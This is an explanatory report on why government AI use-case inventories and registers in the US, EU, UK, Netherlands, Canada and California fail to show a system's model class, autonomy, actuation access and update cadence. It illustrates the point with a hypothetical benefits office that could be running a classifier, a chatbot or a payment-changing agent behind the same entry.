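# Why AI deployment inventories fail to reveal what kind of system is actually running

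## What AI inventories are and what a risk assessor needs to know

An AI inventory is a structured list in which a government or other organisation describes the AI it uses. A typical entry gives a name, the office responsible, a sentence or two about what the AI is for, and a stage such as "pilot" or "deployed". *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US federal inventory, one of the biggest, grew from 710 entries for 2023 to 3,611 for 2025. An inventory entry is the starting point for anyone who has to judge from outside what could go wrong with a system, such as an auditor, a legislator's aide or an official at another agency who wants to buy the same one.

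### Model, system, use case, deployment, agent

A model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes in text, numbers or images and produces a label, a score or new text. Models range from a regression with a dozen coefficients to a large language model, the kind used in chatbots. An AI system is the model plus everything that makes it usable, including the software that supplies its input, the instructions it runs under, the filters on its output and the user's screen. The U.S. Code makes the same distinction in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, which defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, with "model inference" as one of the steps inside it.

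Most government inventories count use cases, meaning the purposes AI serves. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the US inventory, defines a use case in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's work. Use cases and systems do not match one to one. Das and colleagues found two Department of Justice entries for the same commercial product, both titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR", one from the firearms bureau and one from the office that deals with Interpol. A single entry can also cover several systems, since an agency may report some common uses once, however many offices have them.

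A deployment is a particular AI system running in a particular setting, with its model, instructions, tools and permissions. Harm happens at the level of the deployment, so the same model can carry different risks in different deployments. For example, a model whose login can only read files could do very different harm, at worst, from the same model with a login that can change payments.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing each action and carrying it out through tools such as a database or a web browser. The US definition of AI has included agents for years. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) repeats a 2018 statutory definition that includes "an intelligent software agent", and adds that fully autonomous, partly autonomous and non-autonomous systems all count as AI. The inventory therefore lists an agent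 and a simple trained scoring model as the same kind of item.

### Three kinds of public record

Government use-case inventories, such as the American one, list what public bodies do with AI. Legal registration databases contain filings required by law. For example, the EU's AI Act mandates a public database of high-risk systems, and China runs an algorithm filing system with a public lookup page. Firms that build models or sell products publish company disclosures. The best known is the model card, a short document on one model's intended use, test results and limits.

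An AI inventory's title is a poor guide to its contents. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records covering 72 countries. It warns that "AI register", "algorithm dashboard" and "use-case inventory" can each refer to lists that differ in their units, legal status and ways of collecting entries. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares registers in China and the UK, whose purposes range from informing the public about a system to approving it before it reaches the market.

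Inventory records are also poorly linked to model documentation. In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) examined the Dutch national standard for algorithm registers and one developed by a network of European cities, and found that neither has a field for attaching or citing a model card. Readers therefore have no standard way to get from a government entry to the developer's own description of the model.

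### From two cities to 72 countries

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers, both small, on 28 September 2020. Helsinki's covered chatbots that recommended library books or answered questions about pregnancy and parking (Wray, 2020, *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*), and Amsterdam's included a parking-compliance programme and an algorithm that ranked reports about holiday rentals for investigation. Entries described the training data and how people used the output, according to VentureBeat's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency*. City agencies took part voluntarily, and the two cities defined AI differently. The Batch's *Transparency for Smart Cities* reported that Helsinki included simple programs that the public might think of as AI even if experts would not.

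In the United States, a census that same year had found 157 AI uses at 64 of 142 federal agencies. On 3 December 2020, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) required agencies to list their non-classified, non-sensitive AI uses every year, and they began publishing the lists in June 2022. Congress made this a statutory duty that December. The U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2022) limits the duty to five years, so it expires around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it.

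The UK launched a recording standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, and Canada announced its first federal one in November 2025. Germany has at least five separate initiatives but still no federal register. A mapping exercise for the Global Partnership on AI found 69 active repositories worldwide by 2024.

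Mandatory disclosure is nonetheless rare. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, assessed 135 countries and found that 18%, or about 24, require disclosure of government AI systems, the weakest result of all their indicators. More of the countries, 58%, have some general framework on AI transparency, so many governments have transparency rules that do not require them to disclose their own AI systems.

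*Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), an OECD survey of its mostly rich member countries, found that 35 of the 36 governments that took part used AI somewhere. Three (Australia, Canada and Estonia) had a central repository of use cases to which agencies must contribute, another ten had one with optional contributions, and six had an open algorithm register. The answers describe 2023 and 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part, and the United States also requires agencies to list their use cases, so the number of mandatory lists is at least one higher.

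### What the lists are for

The Trump administration's order gave American agencies several reasons to keep AI inventories. It tied adoption of AI to public trust and told agencies to share their inventories with each other, so that people working on common uses could find one another. It also required agencies to check each listed system against the order's principles and, within 120 days, plan to fix or retire any that fell short. Congress later added contractors to the intended readers. Individual agencies have their own reasons too. The EPA wants to understand how it is bringing AI into its workforce, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page. The OECD includes monitoring risks and spotting duplicated work among the uses of a central repository.

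An inventory can serve one purpose well and another badly. A one-line entry is enough for an official looking for duplicated projects, who needs to know a system's purpose, its owner and perhaps its supplier. A compliance officer needs the system's category and a record that somebody carried out the assessment. Public trust requires more, and Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, doubt that the US inventory does much to build it. They found that its descriptions are typically a single sentence, and argue that disclosure increases confidence only alongside real public consultation.

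The best evidence on how registers perform comes from Esther Nieuwenhuizen's research in the Netherlands, which Peljto and colleagues review. Oversight authorities and civil-society watchdogs told her that the published information was of limited use to them, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Registering systems did have a disciplining effect on civil servants, who had to think about whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. Peljto and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that registers work better as internal management tools than as a means of outside scrutiny. That is a problem for risk assessors, who are usually outsiders and need to know what the system can do when it goes wrong, which no other reader strictly needs to know.

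### One entry, three systems

An invented inventory entry from a benefits office might read, "Summarises case files for benefits staff." Some real entries are no more detailed. US agencies classed 445 AI uses as high-impact for 2025, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Government Executive (2026) picked out one of these, a Department of Veterans Affairs entry named "Summarization of Clinical Data".

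The office has 40 clerks who each handle 25 files a day, or 1,000 files in total. Suppose whatever system the entry refers to gets one file in a hundred wrong.

It might be a text classifier. The office trained it two years ago on old files, and it now puts labels such as "medical evidence attached", "change of income" and "possible overpayment" at the top of each new one. The same file gets the same labels every time. Its mistakes are consistent too, so if it misses handwritten doctors' letters, it will miss them all, and the claimants who send them will be harmed. About ten files a day carry a wrong label, but a clerk opens each of them before any money moves. An ordinary test is a useful safeguard. The office can compare the classifier's labels with those people have assigned by hand to a few hundred files, and calculate the error rate for each type of document and each group of claimants.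 The results stay valid until somebody retrains the classifier or the files change.

The system might instead be a chatbot built on a large language model. A clerk pastes in a file, asks for a summary, and may ask follow-up questions. The errors are harder to see because the sentences are fluent. The summary may omit a letter about a lost job or include a date that isn't in the file, and a second summary of the same file may differ. There are still about ten bad files a day, and a clerk still decides each case, but may now rely on the summary without reading the file. The kind of label test that suited the classifier would miss most of these problems. It helps to make the source easy to check, for example by linking each statement to a page and requiring the clerk to open that page before refusing a claim. Clerks also need time to do this, which a manager who bought the chatbot to save time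 may not want to give them.

The third possibility is an agent. It reads the file, writes the summary, notices that the claimant's reported income has changed, works out a new entitlement and enters it in the payment record. It then moves to the next file without anyone present. If the office runs it overnight on a backlog of 40,000 cases, the same error rate produces 400 wrong files by morning, and the worst of these will already have reduced the money someone needs for rent. Checking the quality of the summaries would do little to prevent this, since the damage comes from changing the payment record. The office needs limits on action: a cap on changes per hour, a clerk's approval before any payment is reduced, a log detailed enough to reverse a night's work, and a way to stop the run.

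All three systems summarise case files for benefits staff, so the entry is true of each. To tell them apart, a risk assessor needs four facts that the entry does not include.

| | Text classifier | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model class** (the technical kind of model) | Classifier trained on old files | Large language model | Large language model, run repeatedly with tools |
| **Autonomy level** (how much it does before a person must approve, or can stop, it) | Labels every file; a clerk decides | Answers on request; a clerk decides | Chooses and completes each step alone |
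| **Actuation access** (what it can change outside itself) | A label on the case | Nothing | Payment records |
| **Update cadence** (how often the deployed system changes) | When the office retrains it | When the supplier changes the model, or the office its instructions | The same, and when the office changes its tools |

These don't fit on a single scale from harmless to dangerous because they can vary independently, even though they rise more or less together in this example. If the office gave the agent a read-only login, it would still work through the night unsupervised, so its autonomy would be as high as before, but the worst it could produce would be bad summaries. If the office instead let the agent write to payment records but required a clerk to approve every change, its access would be high and its autonomy low. The risk would then depend on how carefully clerks review requests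 when they get hundreds a day.

Model class matters even when two systems have nearly the same access and autonomy. The classifier and the chatbot both leave the decision to a clerk, and neither can make or change a payment. But they fail in different ways, and an assessor would learn little about one from a test designed for the other.

How often the system is updated determines how long the other answers stay true. If the office tested the chatbot in January and the supplier replaced the model in March, the January results describe a system that is no longer running, even though every word of the inventory entry is still correct.

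The chatbot might not even have its own entry. "Summarizing the key points of a lengthy report" is on OMB's list of common uses that agencies may report collectively, unless they judge the use high-impact.

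## Which systems get an entry

Whether a benefits office's chatbot appears in a public inventory depends on rules that apply before anyone describes it. These rules determine which bodies report, what counts as AI, which uses are exempt, what an agency may withhold, and whether each deployment gets its own line. A system can be left out under any of these rules, and an outside reader can't tell an omitted system from one that doesn't exist.

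### Who reports, and what counts as AI

OMB's 2025 guidance told every US federal agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to file an inventory. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines "agency" to include independent regulators, which the 2020 executive order had left out. The definition excludes the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission, and government-owned sites that contractors run, such as laboratories doing national defence research. Congress and the courts have no duty to report because they are outside the executive branch. Private companies have no duty to report either, including AI developers that use their own models internally.

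Some of the inventory's growth comes from more agencies taking part. The think tank Brookings counted 21 agencies that submitted use cases in 2023, none of them small, and 41 in 2025, 11 of them small.

OMB's memo sets no minimum level of complexity for AI, so a regression with a dozen coefficients counts. Systems that only follow rules people wrote do not count, including robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes. The inventory therefore includes a small statistical model that sorts an office's letters but omits a hand-written formula that the same office uses to cut claimants' payments, however many people the formula affects.

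The inventory also contains systems that aren't in regular operation, because agencies must list pilots, uses in development, and uses retired since the previous inventory. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, most of the uses listed for 2025 were still in development or pilot, and agencies had retired about 9%.

### The research exemption and NASA's 425 entries

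No agency has to list AI that is part of a national security system or that it uses for basic or applied research. An agency must still list research AI if the research aims to produce a particular application for the agency's own use, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved its move into operations. OMB told agencies to lean towards inclusion when in doubt.

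The number of systems an agency lists depends heavily on how it interprets the research rule. NASA reported 18 use cases for 2024 and 425 for 2025, the second-highest count in the government. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA had made no major change in its strategy or its actual use of AI. She attributed the jump to changed reporting requirements and feedback on the 2024 submission, which led NASA to include previously unreported research and development uses. She said most of NASA's AI is still in research or discovery.

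The federal inventory grew 69%, from the 2,133 entries that Das and colleagues count for 2024 to 3,611 in 2025. Without NASA in either year, the rise is about 51%. NASA's entries also made science the most common topic in the inventory. The Department of Energy's list has fluctuated too. It grew in 2023, when the department cited a clarification of what counted as research and development, shrank in 2024, and more than quadrupled to 340 entries in 2025.

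The other agencies still added about 1,000 entries between them, so none of this means the growth is an illusion. Asked whether better reporting or new uses explained the increase, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA." The count alone doesn't show how fast agencies are adopting AI.

### What an agency may withhold

Agencies send one inventory to OMB and publish a separate version. They may remove a use case from the public version if releasing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. OMB doesn't let agencies withhold an entry on the grounds that the system doesn't face the public, or to hide inefficiency, a violation of law or an embarrassment.

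These rules are fairly strict, but outsiders can't easily check whether agencies follow them. The guidance doesn't require agencies to publish a count of the entries they withhold. The closest requirement concerns waivers, which let an agency skip a required safeguard for a particular system. An agency that waives a safeguard for a withheld system must still include that system in published totals. Agencies may also delete the column of ID codes from the public file, which makes it harder to match an entry with last year's.

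### Twenty tasks and one product

OMB's list of common commercial uses has 20 tasks, including drafting documents, generating code, booking travel and unlocking a phone by face. Agencies report these in a separate file, on a form with five columns. In *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from OSHRC, a small commission that hears workplace-safety disputes, the columns are the task, example products, a yes or no, the name of the product the agency uses, and an estimated number of licences or users.

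For some agencies, this form is the whole inventory. The US International Trade Commission (USITC), which investigates imports, found no other AI to report. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) has 11 rows, and nine are for M365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for its office software. Every row gives the number of users as "1-100". One of the nine Copilot tasks is searching for agency information, so the assistant can presumably read some of the commission's files. The form has no place to record which files it can read, whether it can also change them or send an email, or who checks what it drafts.

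Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the 2025 commercial file named Copilot, and that the file includes nothing on data or oversight. In 2024, agencies had marked individual entries against a list of 19 commercial tasks. The share of agencies reporting AI summaries of long reports rose from 39.0% in 2024 to 86.7% in 2025. Some of that increase is real adoption, but some probably comes from the form, because ticking "yes" once is much less work than writing an entry for each use.

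Copilot also appears in the main inventory, where Government Executive counted 102 individual use cases that run on some version of it. Adding these to the 37 agencies would not give the number of Copilot deployments, because an agency-level "yes" might cover one office or fifty.

Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the largest federal agencies had reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to FedScoop. The public record may therefore list only a product name and a range for the number of users for much of the AI that federal staff use most widely.

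The exception for high-impact uses would probably cover the benefits office's agent, because it changes payments by itself. It might well not cover the chatbot, since the office could say that a clerk makes every decision and that the summary is only background. The agency has to establish whether the clerk in this deployment still reads the file before it knows which form to fill in.

### Registration in Europe

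The EU's database covers stand-alone AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. It excludes high-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys or medical devices. The main duty to register falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must register itself and the system before the system reaches the market.

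A public authority that uses a registered type of system must register its use too, but a private company need not. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the developer's entry will be public, but the database won't show that the bank uses it.

Military, defence and national security systems are outside the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure register with national authorities instead of in the EU database. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control systems go into a secure section of the database, which has fewer fields and is open only to the Commission and certain national authorities. So a traveller flagged by a border system can't look that system up.

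A provider can also decide that its own system is exempt despite being on the high-risk list, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. In 2025 the Commission proposed to stop requiring registration in these cases. The law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the member states refused, though they allowed a simplified procedure. Without an entry, outsiders would have had no public evidence that a provider had exempted its system. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes reducing the information that registrants must supply, in order to lower compliance costs.

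The same package of amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or helping the user no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health and safety, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. This affects registration mainly in critical infrastructure, where a system is high-risk only if it is a safety component.

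The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of most high-risk duties:

| High-risk AI | Earlier date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. The original Act had already set that date for such systems if they were on the market before the main deadline. Other systems that reach the market before their deadline can stay there without new obligations unless their design materially changes. The database could therefore be missing many older systems well after 2027.

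The UK and the Netherlands built their lists around effects on people. The British standard applies to central departments and to public bodies delivering services for them. It covers algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly, with exemptions for matters such as national security. An assistant that civil servants use only to draft internal memos needs no record. The Dutch register began without a statutory duty to publish. Official guidance tells public bodies to prioritize high-risk AI and algorithms with legal or otherwise significant effects. It defines "algorithm" broadly enough to include rules that people wrote by hand, so the payment formula missing from the American inventory would belong in the Dutch register.

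### How California found none, and then six

In California, whether a system gets listed can depend heavily on how agencies apply a definition. A 2023 law requires the state's technology department to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use, build, buy or propose. An automated decision system uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. It must assist or replace a human's discretionary decision and materially affect people. It is high-risk if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, including on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice.

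That definition is broad because it covers systems that merely assist and does not require the output to be the main reason for a decision. But the law excludes the legislature, the University of California and the courts. CalMatters (2026) reports that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI clerk that drafts orders and writes research memos, and because courts are excluded, the state's inventory does not have to list it.

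The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) announced the result of the first survey in January 2025. Of 204 agencies, 198 replied, and none reported a high-risk system. The agencies decided for themselves which systems were high-risk. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave some examples, including a system that recommends whether to approve someone's benefits, but referred officials who needed help interpreting the law to their own lawyers.

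The answer was hard to believe. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) recounts that the prison system had reported using software to predict behaviour after release, and that the employment department had used a fraud-detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people over the 2020 holidays.

The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (June 2026), used the same legal definition, but this time the department interviewed agencies that had reported systems and questioned them about their answers. The report listed six systems in use, one in development and one that a university campus had abandoned. One of the six was COMPAS, which the prison system has used for at least a decade. Another prison tool gives people a risk score from 1 to 5, and a score of 5 bars them from certain community re-entry programmes.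 The prison department can't change an automated score, and an appeal has to go to the county that reported the person's criminal history.

The questioning also led six agencies to withdraw seven systems from the list, including a traffic research tool and an AI system for analysing bills, after deciding that these had no material effect on any person. Most of these withdrawals look reasonable. The report names every system and gives the agency's reasons, so readers can dispute the decisions, which they could not do the year before, when the only information was a zero.

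According to CalMatters, the revised list still omits Poppy, a general AI assistant for state employees that was about to go statewide, and the state university system's contract for a version of ChatGPT. The words "simplified output" in the definition may be part of the reason. One of the department's screening questions was whether a system's output was simple and used for an immediate decision, or more complex and part of a wider review. The benefits office's classifier easily fits the definition because it produces labels, but the chatbot's page-long summary may not, even if the clerk reads nothing else.

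### The case for a short list

Agencies have good reasons to leave some things out. OMB calls it "impracticable" to report every instance of off-the-shelf AI separately. If each of the 37 agencies with Copilot filed an entry for each of the nine tasks that the Trade Commission uses it for, the inventory would gain 333 entries that mostly repeated one another. Readers would have to search through them to find the system that scores asylum seekers. Filing the entries would also take staff time, which matters most at a small agency where the person filling in the form has another job.

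Security is a more serious reason in some cases. Details of how a fraud detector works would help people evade it, and a list of an agency's cyber defences would interest an attacker. But this mostly justifies withholding details rather than whole entries, and the American rules already allow that field by field. California published the name and supplier of its unemployment fraud system and the broad kinds of personal data it uses, but withheld the detection rules.

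The main problem with a narrow scope is that officials must decide a system is minor before they have recorded the facts that would show whether it is. The commercial file sorts AI by task, and "summarizing a long report" sounds harmless, but whether it is depends on what the assistant can open and change, and on whether anyone also reads the full report. The reporting burden is a good reason not to require a separate entry for every use, but a much weaker reason not to add a few columns for each product, since the Trade Commission would have had only a handful of products to describe.

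## What governments ask about each system

An official has to fill in a form for each system in scope. If the form has no question about what the system can change, readers will learn this only if the official mentions it. The American, British, Dutch, Canadian and EU forms differ widely, and none has direct questions on all four facts a risk assessor needs.

### Five forms side by side

OMB's 2025 guidance lists every question a US agency might have to answer about a use case. British public bodies fill in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), last revised in May 2025, which has a short summary for the public and a longer part for specialists such as journalists and researchers. The Department for Work and Pensions, the UK's benefits ministry, uses the template's newer field names in its December 2025 record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

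The Dutch questions come from MinBZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), the interior ministry's guide to filling in the national register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes the main fields of Canada's federal register. For the EU, the table follows the original 2024 wording of Annex VIII of the AI Act, which lists what the EU database must contain. "Partly" means that the question applies only to some systems or that a broader question might bring out the answer.

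| | US (2025) | UK | Netherlands | Canada | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model class** | Asked: "AI Classification" | Asked: "Model architecture" | Partly: "Technische werking" (how it works) | Partly: "capabilities" | Partly: "operating logic" |
| **Base model and version** | Not asked | Asked: "Model name", "Model version" | Not asked | Not asked | Partly: "trade name" and other reference for the system |
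| **Autonomy or human involvement** | Partly: "fail-safe" (deployed high-impact uses only) | Asked: "Human review" | Asked: "Menselijke tussenkomst" (human intervention) | Not asked | Partly: "instructions for use" |
| **Actuation access** | Not asked | Partly: "System architecture" | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| **Date of last update to the system** | Not asked | Partly: "Maintenance" | Not asked | Not asked | Partly: "instructions for use" |
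| **Risk** | Partly: "potential impacts" (deployed high-impact uses only) | Asked: "Risks and mitigations" | Asked: "Risicobeheer" (risk management) | Not asked | Partly: "instructions for use" |
| **Appeal** | Partly: "established appeal process" (deployed high-impact uses only) | Asked: "Appeals and review" | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

The EU column depends heavily on the instructions for customers that providers must upload. The AI Act requires these to cover human oversight, foreseeable risks and maintenance, including software updates, so someone who reads them in full may find facts that the database has no field for. Providers of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control don't have to upload the instructions.

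No government in the table asks directly what a system can change. The UK comes closest with its guidance for officials, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), which tells them to describe the "digital services and resources" that a tool uses. Those descriptions should reveal at least some of the tool's connections. The American form covers whether a use case has an "Authorization to Operate", but this security approval shows only that somebody has cleared the system to run, not whether it can write to a payment record.

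The dates in inventories also reveal little about the current system. American agencies give the date when a use case became operational or its pilot began, and Dutch bodies give the month when use began. The public site of the Dutch Algorithm Register also shows when each entry was last changed. Correcting a spelling mistake would presumably update that date, but a supplier could replace the whole model without affecting it. The Dutch form used to have a separate field for whether an algorithm was self-learning. MinBZK dropped it in version 1.0 and told officials to mention this in the technical description instead.

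In the American inventory, the "AI Classification" field should separate the benefits office's text classifier from its chatbot and agent, which are both built on a language model. The chatbot and the agent would be harder to tell apart, unless the office explained in its free-text answer about outputs that the agent changes payments. A fully completed Dutch entry would probably distinguish them better, because the form asks officials to describe how people use, check and adjust the results, and to say so if nobody does. In Canada, the reader would have to rely on the general description.

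### Two British records

The British example shows how much a government can publish when its form has the right fields. Officials must state at least the type of model, and they fill in a separate section for each model in a tool. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator* describes a tool that drafts assessments of how people might defraud a government scheme, and lists three models. The main one is a language model, with "GPT" as its name and "5.2" as its version. The other two, a model that converts text into numbers for searching and a service that removes personal details, both have "N/A" as their version.

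The record has no field for access, but a reader can work most of it out from the long technical description. The tool reads seven guidance documents and any documents that users upload, fills in a spreadsheet, and then deletes the working files. A qualified assessor reviews each draft. The language model also has a little control over the process, because it decides whether the workflow is finished or should restart. That detail appears under "Model task", where someone looking for human oversight could easily miss it.

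The benefits ministry (DWP) was much less open about its fraud model, which scores requests for an advance on a first benefit payment. It withheld 17 fields, including the model's name, version and architecture, under the law-enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. The model's class is still public because DWP's record calls it a "supervised binary classifier", meaning that it learned from past cases to sort requests into two groups.

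The account of human review is unusually specific. Staff receive a mix of requests the model rated high-risk and requests from a control group. They don't see the rating, and nobody tells them that the model made the referral, which should make it harder for them to simply agree with it. The ministry also says it would retrain the model if performance fell significantly or a fairness test found disparities. It gives no dates for past retraining, so a reader can't tell whether last year's fairness results apply to the current version.

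The guidance estimates that writing a record in this much detail takes three to five hours once the official has gathered the information. Gathering it may involve persuading a reluctant supplier to share it. The UK had published 133 records by summer 2026, compared with 3,611 in the American inventory. The difference in scope explains some of that gap, but the British approach has not been tried on anything close to the American scale.

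### Questions left out and questions left blank

The broadest evidence on forms comes from Das and Guha, whose 8,368 records cover 72 countries. In June and July 2026 they searched country by country for public lists of individual AI systems, excluding lists from single cities and agencies. They matched the columns of each list to 23 shared fields. For example, "human review required" and "human involved in the final decision" both counted as human involvement. They checked which of the 23 fields each list had and how often those fields were filled in.

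The paper reports 17 lists but compares 120 pairs, the number 16 lists would produce (16 × 15 ÷ 2). Its methods section also implies 16, since the researchers found 17 national sources, excluded those of Australia, China and India because they could not get the underlying data, and added two transnational collections.

Das and Guha distinguish two reasons why a fact may be missing. A structural omission occurs when the form has no question about it, which a government can fix only by changing the form. If the form has the question but the official leaves it blank, that is a reporting omission, which calls for enforcement or for help in finding the answers.

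The lists very often leave out entire fields. All 16 had fields for a system's name and the organisation responsible, and 15 had one for the type of technology. Only two had a field for risks (the Netherlands and the US), two for an external evaluation (France and the US), and one for an appeal process (the US). If every list had all 23 fields, there would be 368 in total. The researchers counted 187, about half.

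The counts for risk and appeal are slightly too low, since the British form has questions on both and the two records above include answers. The researchers' dataset may have had fewer columns than the published records. If the UK were added, three lists would cover risks and two would cover appeals, so both would still be rare.

The 23 fields include neither a model's version nor its access to other systems. Some governments may still record these facts, because Das and Guha left out technical metadata and fields specific to one source. The British "Model version" field, for example, has no equivalent in their scheme. But the scheme is built around what the lists have in common, so the absence of two of the facts that matter most for risk suggests that governments rarely collect them.

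Governments also show little sign of settling on a common form. On average, two lists shared 53% of the fields that appeared in either one, and the figure ranged from 21% to 85% across pairs. Lists that started within two years of each other were barely more alike than the rest (54.0% against 50.4%), a difference that could easily be chance.

### Why a long form can yield less

The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, the most in the comparison, but the lowest average completion, at 54.9%. An average American entry therefore had about 11 or 12 completed fields. That is still more than in Argentina's inventory, which had five fields, or Singapore's, which had eight, even though every entry in those two was complete.

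A longer form can also yield less information. If officials complete only a third of 20 questions, they provide fewer answers than Singapore gets from eight. Even if they provide more, the answers may be less useful because each entry can have different gaps. A reader can compare all of Singapore's entries on every column, but has to guess about the blanks when counting how many American systems have some safeguard, and agencies that leave a question blank may well differ from those that answer it.

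The rules allow some of the blanks in the American inventory. Agencies have to answer the questions on testing, impacts, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Government Executive counted 445 high-impact uses, about 12% of the inventory, and some of those may not be deployed yet. Agencies can therefore leave the appeal question blank for at least seven in eight entries. Das and Guha give appeals as an example of a field with low completion, so the 54.9% may partly reflect the form's design.

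When a question doesn't apply to an entry, the missing answer is a third kind of gap, between the two already defined. All three can appear as an empty cell in a spreadsheet, so a reader who finds no answer about appeals can't tell whether the agency has no appeals process, skipped the question or didn't have to answer it. Adding a "not required" value would be a simple fix.

The website of the Dutch Algoritmeregister marks only some empty fields. If an official leaves the field on human intervention or risk management empty, the public page displays a notice that nobody has filled it in. Other empty fields disappear from the page, including the explanation of why a body carried out no impact assessment. MinBZK encourages officials to complete every field but notes that none is compulsory, since no law requires the entries. The register's team interviewed users and listed the improvements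 they most often wanted, starting with fewer empty and badly completed fields.

A completion rate can also overstate how much information an inventory contains. A program that checks only for empty cells would count the benefits ministry's 17 withheld fields and the fraud authority's "N/A" entries as complete. Openly withholding a field is much better than leaving it blank, because readers know that an answer exists, but they still don't have it.

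### Two lists of one country

Das and Guha also tested whether separate lists covering the same country contain the same systems. They compared national lists with two transnational collections, the larger being Public Sector Tech Watch, which covers Europe. Software suggested 490 possible matches based on titles, organisations, dates, web addresses and descriptions. The researchers reviewed each one by hand and confirmed 81. All but one came from these four countries:

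| Country | Entries in national list | Entries in Public Sector Tech Watch | Confirmed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 |

The British lists are almost the same length, but only six systems are known to be in both. Someone who combined them would have 262 apparently different entries, about twice as many as either list has. The only other match was a US entry. The second transnational collection had only two to ten entries for each country compared, so we can learn very little from its near-total lack of overlap.

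Low overlap doesn't prove that either list is wrong. One may include local projects or pilots that the other leaves out, and in Norway the shared entries were much more likely to be pilots than the other entries in the European collection. The comparison probably also missed some matches, because two offices can describe the same system under different names. Das and Guha had no complete list of true matches to test their method against. When they call an entry unique, they mean only that they could not confirm a counterpart. A shared identifier would have made much of this matching unnecessary. The Dutch form had a field for a national ID, but the ministry removed it in version 1.0.

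### Canada's 409 systems

Canada's register shows in more detail what entries leave out. Das, Tessono and colleagues studied all 409 systems in it, from 42 federal bodies. They counted the answers in the structured fields, then coded the descriptions using a framework that covers the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it, and the discretion of the people who use it. The first author did the initial coding, and the other three discussed and revised it. They did not measure how far they agreed, so the counts are firmer evidence than the interpretations.

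Of the systems in the register, 86.3% are designed for government employees. That figure describes only who operates the systems, so it doesn't show how much they affect the public. SSAName3, for example, is a border agency tool for staff that flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Travellers never use it but may be stopped because of it. The percentage also includes systems that were not yet in use, since 44% of the registered systems were still in development and 39% were in production.

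According to Das, Tessono and colleagues, the register contains almost no information on how border officers interpret SSAName3's flags. A flag might be a suggestion that officers can ignore or a trigger for mandatory screening, and these would carry very different risks. Some other entries state that people make the final decision but seldom explain how the system's output fits into it.

Many of the systems need staff to set thresholds, interpret probabilities or check generated text, but the entries also rarely describe how staff are trained to do this or to recognise a failure. The researchers also found many descriptions of classification and summarising that leave out the possibility of error. These entries don't specify who has to catch mistakes or how much time that person has.

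The researchers attribute these omissions to an outlook that treats AI as reliable equipment and neglects the work around it. That may be right, but the register's design is a simpler explanation for much of what they found. The fields they describe cover purpose, users, status, capabilities, data, results and suppliers, but not human review or training, so officials could have answered every question fully and still left both out. The study also can't show that departments fail to train their staff, because it examined only the register.

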